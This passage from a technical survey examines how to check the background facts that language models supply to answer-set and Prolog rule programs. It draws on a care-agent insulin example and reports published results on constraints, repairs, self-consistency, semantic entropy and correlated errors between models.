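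ARGOS used an average of 18.4 chains of reasoning per problem, slightly fewer than the 20 used by self-consistency, but the number varied widely between puzzles. Most CLUTRR puzzles needed only 10, yet a strict limit of 20 lowered accuracy on the hardest ones from 65% to 54%. The average can therefore understate how much computation a check uses on the cases that most need it.

### Why ARGOS's proof fails for rules with exceptions

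Cotnareanu and colleagues prove that the choice of commonsense statements cannot change the answer, assuming that commonsense never contradicts the premises and that adding a statement never removes a conclusion. The insulin program breaks the second assumption, because adding the true fact `safer_option(tell)` changes the verdict from "permitted" to "forbidden" without any contradiction.

*Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) discusses an example from the philosopher John Horty. A child who hears "do not eat with your fingers" will wrongly apply the rule to asparagus unless someone mentions that asparagus is an exception, even though the child has learned nothing false.

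The first condition can fail even in ordinary logic problems. In one puzzle that caused problems for ARGOS, Fido is either a Bengal tiger or a cat. When prompted without context, the model classifies Fido as a dog, which contradicts the premises.

### Circumstances that reverse moral judgements

Researchers have collected many circumstances that change people's judgements, and testers could use these to write tests with realistic omissions. Rudinger and colleagues started this work in 2020 with the dataset δ-NLI, described in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024). Crowdworkers wrote details that strengthened or weakened a conclusion. For example, people on a stage are probably performing for an audience, but this is less likely if they are at a rehearsal. One part of the dataset, δ-SOCIAL, applies the same method to social norms.

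*ClarifyDelphi* (2022) trained a model to ask about the circumstance most likely to change a moral judgement, such as whether it is wrong to lie to a friend. Rao and colleagues, in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023), used models to generate over 1.2 million entries of circumstances and explanations for 116,000 actions.

Newer datasets are smaller but control the changes more carefully:

- *Morality is Contextual* (2025) has 300 scenarios about killing, deceiving and breaking the law. For each, people from a group of 101 chose between blame, support and a neutral response.
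- *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) has 302 dilemmas with altered contexts. The available actions and main outcomes stay the same, and the researchers measure how far each change shifts a model's choice.
- *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) adds details that should not affect the judgement, which could serve as controls.

None of these datasets includes a rule program, so a tester would have to write the rules, turn each circumstance into a fact and use the solver to check whether deleting that fact changes the verdict. It may also be unclear which fact a circumstance affects. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) points out that the crowdworkers for δ-NLI did not have to target any particular part of a conclusion. The human judgements in *Morality is Contextual* could also help, since a wide split would suggest that the case depends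 on something contested.

### The nearest evidence

No published study appears to have tested all four kinds of check on the same ethical or policy cases, with known errors and all three measures. *OpenIKLR* uses a solver to test the logic of model-written premises and a language model to test their truth, but its main result is that the whole system outperforms other reasoning methods.

Xiao and Cai gave three models 69 bankruptcy cases and asked how much of a couple's property federal law would leave unprotected from creditors. Some prompts included intermediate amounts from an existing benchmark, and a number of these were wrong. Before running the models, the researchers identified 19 cases where treating those amounts as limits would change the answer.

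| Model | Benchmark's amounts | Corrected amounts | No amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 50 | 68 | 69 |
| GPT6 Luna | 66 | 68 | 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 64 | 69 |

Each score is the number of correct answers out of 69. With the benchmark's amounts, Haiku failed on 16 of the 19 marked cases and 3 of the other 50. All three of GPT6 Luna's failures and three of Gemma's four were also in the marked group. The experiment shows that researchers can predict fairly well where false inputs will cause wrong answers, though it did not test a check.

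Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, come closest to reporting the three measures. Their system has a model translate a text into facts twice and answers only if both translations lead the solver to the same verdict. A model then rechecks the facts behind that verdict against the source. On ContractNLI, a benchmark about confidentiality agreements, the researchers kept the translations fixed and measured what the recheck added:

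| Model | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 63 of 252 (25%) | 51 (about 3%) |
| Seed | 8 of 128 (6%) | 14 (about 2%) |

The percentages of correct answers are estimates from the system's reported accuracy and coverage. The recheck withheld few correct answers, but it missed at least three-quarters of the errors left after the comparison. With Seed, most of the answers it withheld were correct. The facts came from a contract, so a model could compare them with a sentence in the text. Results for background facts could be worse.

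Li and colleagues also work out when extra checking is worth the cost. On 240 legal questions that needed several steps of reasoning, they calculated that using two translations and a restricted set of predicates is worthwhile if:

```
2 × cost of a wrong answer > 6 × cost of an abstention + 145,422 × cost of a token
```

The extra checking uses about 600 more tokens per question. If tokens cost almost nothing, it is worthwhile only when a wrong answer is more than three times as harmful as an abstention. For the care agent, withholding a verdict while the resident is unconscious could be nearly as harmful as getting it wrong, in which case the extra checking would not be worthwhile.

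## Checking background facts for contradictions

Testing for contradictions adds the least work per case of the four kinds of check. The solver runs anyway, and the check needs no extra model calls, searches or reviewers unless it finds something wrong. Most of the work comes earlier, when someone writes the constraints.

### Types, ranges and predicate names

An integrity constraint eliminates any answer set in which its body holds. The simplest ones check types and ranges:

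```
:- safer_option(A), not action(A).
:- age(P,N), N > 120.
```

The first constraint requires anything inside `safer_option` to be an action under consideration, so it rejects the misplaced argument in `safer_option(call_ambulance)`. If the program also listed `call_ambulance` as an action, the same mistake would pass. The second constraint rejects a recorded age of 850 but accepts 58 for a resident who is really 85.

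Neither constraint would flag `medical_info(insulin_use)`, because ASP accepts any predicate name. A short script can catch this by comparing each predicate's name and number of arguments with a list of those the policy uses. Errors of form like this are the easiest to remove. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs similar checks on Prolog translations of a model's reasoning before testing the logic. With feedback from the system's audit, translation errors fell from 20.1% of cases to almost none within three rounds.

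### A constraint that exposes the missing ambulance

Constraints can also rule out combinations of facts. Suppose that the care agent's case log records that an ambulance is within reach, and that a care manager has written a constraint about it:

```
ambulance_reachable.
:- ambulance_reachable, action(A), emergency(A), not safer_option(A).
```

The constraint requires a safer option than the action under consideration whenever there is an emergency and an ambulance is within reach. As before, the model has supplied `health_info(insulin_use)` and `emergency(tell)` but nothing about safer options. The body of the constraint therefore holds for `tell`, which eliminates the program's only answer set. Clingo prints "UNSATISFIABLE", whereas without the constraint it would have wrongly returned "permitted".

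The condition `not safer_option(A)` lets the constraint detect an omission. Database researchers often work with *denial constraints*, which forbid certain facts from appearing together. These constraints can expose a false fact but not a missing one.

The care manager could have written a rule instead, with `safer_option(A)` as its head and the other three conditions as its body. The program would then have added the missing fact and returned "forbidden", with no sign that anything had been wrong. A constraint is suitable when the connection between the conditions is reliable enough to justify checking the facts but not reliable enough to justify changing them automatically.

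The software that reads the result has to treat "no answer set" as a separate outcome. If it only checks for `permitted(tell)`, it will report "forbidden" when there is no answer set, even though the solver produced no verdict.

### Three repairs and two verdicts

The contradiction shows that something is wrong but not what. Assuming that `action(tell)` is beyond doubt, three changes would each remove it:

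| Repair | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Delete `emergency(tell)` | forbidden |
| Add `safer_option(tell)` | forbidden |
| Delete `ambulance_reachable` | permitted |

The resident might only be asleep, the model might have overlooked the ambulance, or the phone network might have failed after the log entry. Nothing in the program favours one explanation over the others.

The emergency, the ambulance and the absence of a safer option cannot all hold, but any two of them can, so they form a *minimal conflict*. A *repair* is a minimal change to the facts that satisfies every constraint. *Cautious reasoning* accepts a conclusion only if it holds under every repair. Salimi and Bertossi (2014), in *Causality in Databases*, define the consistent answers to a database query in the same way. Here two of the three repairs lead to "forbidden" and the third leads to a different verdict, so cautious reasoning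 leaves the case undecided. The majority doesn't matter, because the number of ways to reach a verdict doesn't indicate how likely it is.

The result depends on which facts the operator is willing to question. If the operator completely trusts the device that produced the log, only the first two repairs remain, and cautious reasoning gives "forbidden". That verdict still relies on `health_info(insulin_use)`, which is not involved in the conflict and stays the same in every repair. A stability test would also vary that fact if the operator had listed it as doubtful.

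Another way to narrow the choice is to consider only the repairs with the fewest changes. In the six-fact database that Bertossi used to compute causes, this would keep five facts, whereas only two facts are common to all repairs.

Choosing the smallest repairs assumes, sometimes wrongly, that a few errors are more likely than many. Suppose the log also records that an ambulance is on its way, and another constraint requires any ambulance on its way to be within reach. Rejecting the log now means deleting two facts, while the other repairs still change one each. The smallest repairs would all give "forbidden", even if both log entries came from the same faulty device.

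### Finding the conflict with a solver

"UNSATISFIABLE" does not tell the operator which facts conflict. To find out, a programmer can give each doubtful assumption a switch:

```
{ keep(health); keep(emergency); keep(ambulance); keep(no_safer) }.
health_info(insulin_use) :- keep(health).
emergency(tell)          :- keep(emergency).
ambulance_reachable      :- keep(ambulance).
safer_option(tell)       :- not keep(no_safer).
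```

These lines replace the corresponding facts. A constraint such as `:- not keep(health).` forces a switch on, and clingo can set the others either way. *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026) defines minimal conflicts and correction sets in general terms. A set of switches is a minimal conflict if there is no answer set when all of them are forced on, but there is one when any smaller subset is. A set of switches is a correction set if releasing them allows an answer set while all the others stay on. The minimal correction sets correspond to the repairs.

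*From Errors to Proofs* (2026) finds a minimal conflict by *deletion filtering*. Applied to the insulin case, the method works as follows:

1. Force all four switches on. There is no answer set.
2. Release `keep(health)`. There is still no answer set, so this assumption is not needed for the conflict and can stay released.
3. Release each of the other three in turn. An answer set appears every time, so force that switch on again before trying the next.
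4. The three switches that are still forced on are the minimal conflict.

The switches matter because, under negation as failure, deleting a plain fact from an ASP program can create a contradiction as well as remove one. Deleting `safer_option(tell)` would create one here. Releasing a switch only gives clingo more choices, so it can never create a contradiction.

Conflicts and repairs also determine each other. *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025) restates a result, dating back to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work, that a minimal conflict is a minimal set that shares at least one member with every repair. The insulin case has one conflict with three members, so it has three repairs of one change each. A program with ten separate conflicts like this would have 3¹⁰ (59,049) repairs, and listing them all would be a poor way to reason cautiously.

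Finding a single repair is easier. *On Minimal Corrections in ASP* (2014) describes a method that starts with an empty set of assumptions and adds to it as long as the program still has an answer set. The assumptions left out form a repair. In the insulin case, however, the verdict from a single repair would depend on the order in which the method tried the assumptions.

### False facts that fit together

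A contradiction check cannot detect a false set of facts that satisfies every constraint. Suppose again that all three insulin facts are true, so "forbidden" is the correct verdict, and that the log records an ambulance within reach. The table shows the results of applying the ambulance constraint to some of the errors from the previous section.

| Error in the model's facts | Verdict without the constraint | Result with the constraint |
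|---|---|---|
| Omits `safer_option(tell)` | permitted | contradiction |
| Omits `health_info(insulin_use)` | permitted | permitted |
| Writes `medical_info` for `health_info` | permitted | permitted |
| Omits both the emergency and the safer option | forbidden | forbidden |

Each of the first three errors changes the verdict, but the constraint catches only the first, and only because the log records whether an ambulance was within reach.

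Another constraint can catch the second and third errors:

```
:- discloses(A,I), not health_info(I), not -health_info(I).
```

The last condition uses ASP's stricter negation. It requires the program to classify everything an action discloses as health information or not. If the model omits a classification, the program has no answer set. The model can still wrongly write `-health_info(insulin_use)`, and the program will then permit a disclosure it should forbid, but the error is in an explicit line that a reviewer can question.

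### Who writes the constraints

The ambulance constraint is also background knowledge, and it omits the same exceptions as the model's faulty rule about phoning an ambulance. If the ambulance would arrive too late, the constraint could reject a correct set of facts and delay help.

Subject experts are the obvious people to write the constraints. Each constraint applies to every later case, so it deserves more care than anyone could give to each case's facts. However, experts will tend to cover only the mistakes they can imagine.

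A language model could write constraints with less human effort. But if it omits the ambulance when listing facts, it may also omit it when writing constraints. Models even miss constraints that are stated in their input. When Ishay and Lee had reasoning models turn logic puzzles into ASP, the programs left out 46 required constraints in total. The number rose to 66 with a long guide to ASP in the prompt and fell to 32 with a short one. Constraints on background facts are probably harder to write, because no text lists them. A sensible compromise is to have a model propose constraints and a person review them before any case depends on them.

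Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, used OpenAI's o1 to translate the regulations for CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme, into constraints, each stored with its citation. The model also translated the explanations that counties had given applicants for their decisions. A solver then tested whether the rules, the explanation, the recorded facts and the outcome were consistent with one another.

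In one case, a county stopped a person's benefits because the household's recorded income of $2,678.41 exceeded the $2,082.00 limit. The solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible", the solver reported a contradiction and identified the income rule. They tested 50 cases with both the original and changed outcomes, and the solver gave the expected result 97.7% of the time. It was less reliable at identifying the rule involved. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed rules and wrongly named ones, ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

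Reversing the outcome creates about the plainest contradiction possible, so the 97.7% result is weak evidence of how well the check catches subtler faults. The check also tests whether an explanation is consistent with the regulations, not whether its facts are true. In the example, most of the income was $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit. If the county had recorded a benefit that the claimant never received, the explanation would have passed just as easily. And because o1 translated both the law and the explanations, it could have misread a term the same way in each. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also caution that a contradiction means the explanation fails to justify the decision, which may still be right.

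### Repairs that delete a true fact

Software that repairs contradictions automatically can delete true facts. In the insulin case, a program that could only delete facts would have to remove either the fact about the emergency or the one about the ambulance. Both are true, and the error is that `safer_option(tell)` is missing.

Deleting the emergency would even give the correct verdict, "forbidden", but the same repair could make another verdict dangerously wrong. If the policy also required the agent to phone for help in an emergency, the deletion would cancel that duty and leave the resident unconscious with no help coming.

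The order in which facts arrive can have a similar effect. VeriCoT, which Feng and colleagues built to check a model's step-by-step reasoning, discards any proposed premise that contradicts what it has already accepted. If it accepted a false premise first, it would discard a later true premise that contradicted the false one.

In *LLM-Based Typed Hyperresolution for Commonsense Reasoning with Knowledge Bases*, Toroghi, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2025) leave the choice of repair to a person. Their system combines a large collection of axioms with a small language model that estimates whether one description implies another. In a recipe example, the model scored the link from "souvlaki" to "Mediterranean" too low and the link from "cuttlefish" to "fish" too high. A person can add the first link to a list of required axioms, which sets its score to 1, and the second to a list of forbidden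 ones, which sets its score to 0. Toroghi and colleagues prove that the system will then rank a proof using the required link above the original proof and give any proof using the forbidden link the lowest priority. The correction also carries over to later cases.

The proofs apply only after someone has spotted the mistake. The system does not test whether a link is true, so the accuracy of the two lists depends on the person who wrote them. The system scored 97% and 95% on two collections from which the researchers had removed one necessary rule per question, while the best competing methods scored 77% and 68%. The model might, for example, supply the link that paying taxes implies earning revenue. A homeowner with no income may still owe property tax, so a benefits program that relied on this link could refuse someone who qualifies.

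### Sending the contradiction back to the model

After each run of clingo, the model in Ishay and Lee's system either revises its program or accepts the result. Revision raised average accuracy across five models from 54.6% to 78.0%. It mainly removed syntax errors, which clingo's messages describe. The number of programs that ran but gave a wrong answer rose by 10, probably because fixing the syntax exposed other faults. The number of programs with no answer set fell only from 116 to 104.

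Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong in 5% of the cases it accepted, and DeepSeek V3 in 37%. Revision also lowered Gemini's accuracy from 97.5% to 93.8% on questions about whether a conclusion holds in at least one answer set. Clingo tests only coherence here, and the model does the comparison with the puzzle's text. Background facts would have no such text to be compared with.

Ishay and Lee suggest that extracting the conflict would give models more information than a bare "UNSATISFIABLE". *From Errors to Proofs* does this for constraint problems. It argues that a model that learns only that the solver found no solution will probably abandon the conclusion that none exists, even when that conclusion is correct. Naming the conflict gives the model a reason to keep it. However, the conflict comes entirely from the model's own program, so it doesn't show which of the conflicting statements is true.

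*Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) repairs syntax errors by including the solver's error message in the prompt. If a program runs but gives the wrong answer, the prompt has to include the right answer, which a care agent doesn't have.

### Reasoning that is valid but rests on a false premise

For each step of an answer, VeriCoT's solver reports a contradiction if the step conflicts with what came before. If the step already follows from what came before, the system accepts it. Otherwise, a model proposes premises, and the system reports the step as ungrounded if those premises do not support it. A step can also fail because the model cannot translate it into logic.

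The system depends heavily on the premises that the model adds. Adding them raised the share of answers to tax questions that passed from 0.6% to 15.2%. The first three columns of this table come from Feng and colleagues' results. The last two are calculated from those, counting any answer that did not pass as withheld.

| Questions | Answers passed | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, passed answers | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld |
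|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 89% | 44% |
| Biomedical | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 79% | 74% |
| Tax | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 90% | 83% |

The system withheld 90% of the wrong tax answers, but it withheld 85% of all tax answers, so withholding the same number at random would have caught nearly as many errors. The check is much more useful on the logic puzzles, where the text supplies nearly all the rules. On biomedical questions, it withheld almost as large a share of the correct answers as of the wrong ones.

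Feng and colleagues also gave the results back to the model and asked it to revise its reasoning. The share of answers that passed rose to 60.1% on the puzzles, 33.4% on biomedical questions and 25.2% on tax. The revisions made the reasoning more coherent but barely changed accuracy, which fell by 1.7 points on the puzzles and rose by 0.6 points on biomedical questions and 1.4 points on tax.

The solver would accept the premise that the sky is purple, an example from Feng and colleagues, as long as no earlier statement contradicted it. Only their judge model tests whether premises are true, and including its comments in the feedback made little difference. SymDiag has the same limitation because it tests whether each step follows from earlier ones. On 240 reasoning traces that people had audited, its F1 score for detecting faulty reasoning was 70.7 out of 100, the highest of the methods Cui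 and colleagues compared.

### Keeping a contradiction local

In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement. In ASP, a single violated constraint removes every answer set, so a contradiction about storing medicines could leave the agent with no verdict about the neighbour. *Paraconsistent* logics avoid this by letting a statement be both supported and refuted without affecting unrelated conclusions.

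*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) builds such a logic around a language model. For each atom, the system asks the model separately whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. The statement counts as true if only the first answer is yes, and false if only the second is. If both are yes, the model's knowledge is contradictory, and if neither is, the model lacks the knowledge to decide. For the care agent, the system would ask about `safer_option(tell)` even though the model had never mentioned it, provided the atom was on the list.

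They tested six models on 800 question-and-answer pairs from two factual benchmarks. Asking the two questions, rather than asking once whether a statement was true, raised the F1 score by 0.062 on the statements the system judged. The system declined to judge about 46% of all statements and used roughly twice as many tokens. Models contradicted themselves on about 30% of the statements by both verifying and refuting them. On one benchmark, this rate ranged from 20% for Claude models to 59% for GPT models, so a contradiction may depend more on the model than on the fact.

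The researchers also built a collection of 228 statements about medicines, including deliberately false rules, such as one implying that opioids are not addictive. The rules produced 712 further conclusions. GPT-4o's answers conflicted with the collection in 92 places, including all 25 opioids, but these conflicts did not stop the rest of the reasoning. An ordinary consistency check would have missed these errors because nothing else in the collection contradicted the false rules. GPT-4o could neither verify nor refute that aspirin is safe for the heart, which is reasonable because the answer depends on the patient.

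Of the systems described here, this one comes closest to testing whether conclusions are true, because it compares each one with knowledge from outside the program, although that knowledge is the model's own memory. The researchers wrote the false rules themselves and chose errors that GPT-4o could detect. If GPT-4o had written the rules, it might well have failed to detect its own mistakes.

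## Agreement between samples and between models

A false set of facts can satisfy every constraint, so comparing it with a second set can also help. If one set includes `safer_option(tell)` and the other leaves it out, one of them is wrong, even if neither breaks a constraint.

The simplest way for an operator to get that second opinion is to run the same model again. Its output varies from run to run, and the differences can reveal uncertain facts, but not an error the model repeats every time. A different model may not make the same error. The operator can also compare different methods, such as the rule program's verdict and the model's own answer to the whole question. A fact under the wrong predicate affects only the program, so the two methods are less likely to fail together.

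### Comparing facts or comparing verdicts

Suppose one sample contains `health_info(insulin_use)` and `emergency(tell)`, and another contains only `emergency(tell)`. Both lead to the verdict "permitted", so a check that compares verdicts would release it, while a check that compares facts would delay it over a harmless difference.

However, comparing verdicts can also hide errors. Suppose the phone network is down, so there is an emergency but no safer option, and the correct verdict is "permitted". Two samples get this wrong in different ways:

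| Sample | Health information | Emergency | Safer option | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | omitted | omitted | forbidden |
| B | yes | yes | yes | forbidden |

The verdicts match, so the system would release a wrong verdict. Comparing the facts would have shown that the samples disagree about both the emergency and the safer option.

A stability test can combine the advantages of both. The system leaves open every fact on which the samples differ. For samples A and B, "permitted" and "forbidden" are both possible, so the system withholds the verdict. In the earlier pair, only `health_info(insulin_use)` is in dispute, and the verdict is "permitted" either way, so the system can release it without settling the dispute. The test needs a few extra solver runs and no extra model calls, but it does not catch a false fact that appears in every sample.

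### Self-consistency and semantic entropy

Researchers introduced *self-consistency*, a vote among several sampled answers, to improve accuracy. But many systems now treat the share of matching samples as a measure of confidence (Ding, 2026, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*). If nine of ten samples include `emergency(tell)`, such a system would assign it 90% confidence.

*Semantic entropy* also allows for differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it, and its simplest form has three steps:

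1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Calculate how evenly the answers are spread across the groups.

The last step uses the formula for entropy, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i:

```
H = − Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ)
```

If all ten answers say a safer option exists, H is 0. If seven say so and three deny it, H is 0.88, and an even split gives 1. A high value suggests that the answers are guesses. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy detected errors better than confidence measures based on the probabilities of individual tokens, the pieces of words a model generates.

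Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect *confabulations*, meaning wrong answers that are arbitrary and so tend to change from sample to sample. If a model gives the same answer ten times, the entropy is 0 whether the answer is right or wrong.

Grouping by meaning can also hide a wrong predicate, because `medical_info(insulin_use)` and `health_info(insulin_use)` would probably end up in the same group. A system should therefore check predicate names before grouping.

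### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose three models each get a yes-or-no fact wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. A system that accepted a fact only when all three agreed would catch 99% of any one model's errors.

Now suppose that in 5% of cases something misleads all three at once. Each model is still wrong 10% of the time overall, so its error rate r in the remaining cases must satisfy:

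```
0.05 + 0.95 × r = 0.10        so r ≈ 0.053
all three wrong = 0.05 + 0.95 × r³ ≈ 0.0501
```

All three models are now wrong together in about 5% of cases, 50 times as often as before, and the check catches only half of any one model's errors. The models agree in 86% of cases instead of 73%, so an operator who chose models by how often they agreed would pick the worse set.

Adding models doesn't remove the 5%. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result for majority votes. Let S be everything the voters have in common in a given case, and p(S) the chance that a voter is right in that case. As the number of voters grows:

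```
P(majority wrong) → P( p(S) < 1/2 )
```

As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If the voters' shared influences never push p(S) below one half, the majority of a large enough group will still be right.

*Odds Law* also gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of n is worth, where γ is the correlation between voters:

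```
n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)
```

In the example, γ is about 0.47, so three models are worth about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more similar models could not raise this above 1/γ, or about 2.1.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Real models can be even more alike than this. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions that called for rough estimates of quantities, in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 samples were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Between different models the correlation was 0.591, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Combining 30 samples from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%.

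After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted a model's average error on a question, the remaining errors in its samples were uncorrelated, so nearly all of the correlation between samples came from the model making a similar mistake on that question each time. Making the output more random changed the combined error by at most about 1%. Letting the models read each other's answers and revise their own reduced the spread within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. Such discussion would make agreement less useful for detecting errors, because the models converge whether or not they are right. The models were fairly small, though, and errors on yes-or-no facts may behave differently from errors on estimates.

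Ding's audit tested larger models on multiple-choice questions. Fifty-three members of a graduate course collected 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer for 77% of questions, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. GPT-4.1-mini was about as accurate overall, but it reached 80% agreement on fewer questions, and its majority answer was wrong for 36% of them.

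Changing the prompt often made no difference. The participants wrote their own prompts, yet GPT-4.1 gave everyone who asked the same wrong answer on 28% of the questions. Changing the order of the options had more effect. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept choosing the same content on only 56%, so some of its apparent confidence came from an option's position. A care agent could run a similar test by asking the model whether there is a safer option than telling the neighbour, and then whether telling the neighbour is the safest option. If the model answers yes to both, its agreement across samples is weak evidence that it is right.

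GPQA questions are much harder than most background facts, so the 48% figure is not a good estimate for a care agent. Ding also notes that some of the answer keys may be wrong. But the audit shows that agreement alone cannot establish how reliable an answer is. Agreement was more useful for saving computation. Stopping once the samples reached a consensus reduced the number of samples needed by 60% without increasing majority errors.

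Models from different companies can make the same errors, which limits the benefit of comparing their answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company made somewhat more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing two models with more accurate ones could therefore leave fewer errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by comparison.

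A true-or-false fact has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong about it always agree. For background facts, the important question is how often both are wrong, which the 60% figure doesn't measure.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote among all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for an operator who already knows which model is best. But an operator without local test results might still do better with a vote, because the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and their average accuracy was only about 0.75.

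At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the models collectively know the answer.

The same results allow a rough estimate of how well disagreement between models warns of errors. Gemini got about 276 questions right and 29 wrong. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5. If a system released Gemini's answer only when all 15 models agreed, at most 5 of the 29 errors would get through, so it would catch at least 83% of them. But it would also withhold 181 of the 276 correct answers, or 66%, which few operators would accept.

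A system can set its voting threshold between a simple majority and unanimity. If wrongly permitting a disclosure is worse than wrongly forbidding it, the system could require more votes for "permitted". *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, then uses it to choose thresholds when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. A threshold chosen on the assumption that errors are independent could be badly wrong.

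Operators can also look for models that make different errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how much shorter two of their responses became when compressed together. On a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar averaged 0.086, which is still above chance. When similarity was judged by the meaning of the responses instead, the two averages were nearly equal, at 0.141 and 0.139. An operator who has test cases with known facts can instead count directly how often two models are wrong on the same case.

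### Requiring agreement on tax calculations

The clearest test of agreement with a rule program comes from *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*. It uses the 100 cases in the SARA dataset that ask how much tax a person owes. In the main comparison, people had written the tax rules in Prolog, and a model wrote only the facts of each case:

1. Another model chose the five most similar cases from the other 99. The prompt included these cases along with facts that people had written for them.
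2. The model translated the new case into facts.
3. Prolog applied the rules. If the program failed or took more than ten seconds, the system withheld its answer.
4. An answer counted as right only if it matched the correct tax to the nearest dollar.

The researchers then tried accepting an answer only if two separate attempts gave the same amount. This check compares verdicts, so two programs with different facts could still pass. In one version, both attempts used the Prolog rules. In another, the model also calculated the tax directly from the text of the statutes and the case, and the system compared that amount with the Prolog result.

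They estimated the cost of each method by assuming that the provider pays for its mistakes:

```
cost of one case =
  amount overstated           if the answer is too high
  0.2 × amount understated    if it is too low by more than
                              both $5,000 and 10% of the tax owed
  $270                        if the system withholds its answer
  0                           otherwise
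```

The 20% is the US penalty for a substantial understatement, and $270 is the average cost of filing a tax return. The average over all 100 cases is the *break-even price*, the least the provider could charge without losing money. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the model, which was under $1 per question.

| Model | What had to agree | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Break-even price |
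|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | nothing (one sample) | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1 | two samples | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |
| GPT-4.1 | one sample and a direct answer | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143.10 |
| GPT-5 | nothing (one sample) | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5 | two samples | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
| GPT-5 | one sample and a direct answer | 71 | 5 | 24 | $64.98 |

For GPT-4.1, requiring two samples to agree removed three wrong answers and six right ones. The price fell by more than $200 because at least one of the removed errors was very expensive. The eight errors in the single sample cost about $23,400 in total, and the five that remained after the check cost $228. This result depends on a few cases, and the researchers' 90% interval for the $247.99 figure is plus or minus $342.

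Withholding answers when GPT-4.1's program and direct answer disagreed removed every error, but it also lost 40 of the programs' 87 right answers. GPT-4.1 got only 48 cases right when it answered directly, so its direct answer often disagreed with a correct program. The entire $143.10 cost came from withholding 53 answers. To work well as a check, a method has to be accurate as well as different from the one it checks.

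For GPT-5, requiring two samples to agree almost doubled the price, adding $13.50 per case to the $15.78 for a single sample. The paper's discussion gives $15.78 as the price with agreement, but its results table lists it for a single sample. Agreement removed three wrong answers, a third of the errors, but these had added nothing to the cost, presumably because they understated the tax by too little to incur a penalty. The whole increase came from withholding five more answers, at $270 each.

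The totals also suggest that both models made the same costly mistake and repeated it when asked again. Subtracting the cost of withheld answers leaves $228 in losses from wrong answers over the 100 cases, both for GPT-4.1 with two samples and for GPT-5 with one or two. Requiring agreement with a direct answer reduced this to zero for GPT-4.1 and to $18 for GPT-5, so using a different method seems to have caught a mistake that another sample or another model would have missed.

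Weaker models gained more from agreement. DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers fell from 18 to 9, and its break-even price fell from $469 to $271. That is still slightly more than the $270 it would cost to send every case to a person.

The formula suits tax better than care. It assigns no cost to a small understatement, so two errors of the same size can have very different costs depending on their direction. It also assigns the same cost to every withheld answer, whereas the harm from withholding a care verdict depends on how urgent the case is.

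### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, launched Automated Reasoning checks in August 2025. The service compares several translations of the same text to test whether a chatbot's answers comply with a written policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses.

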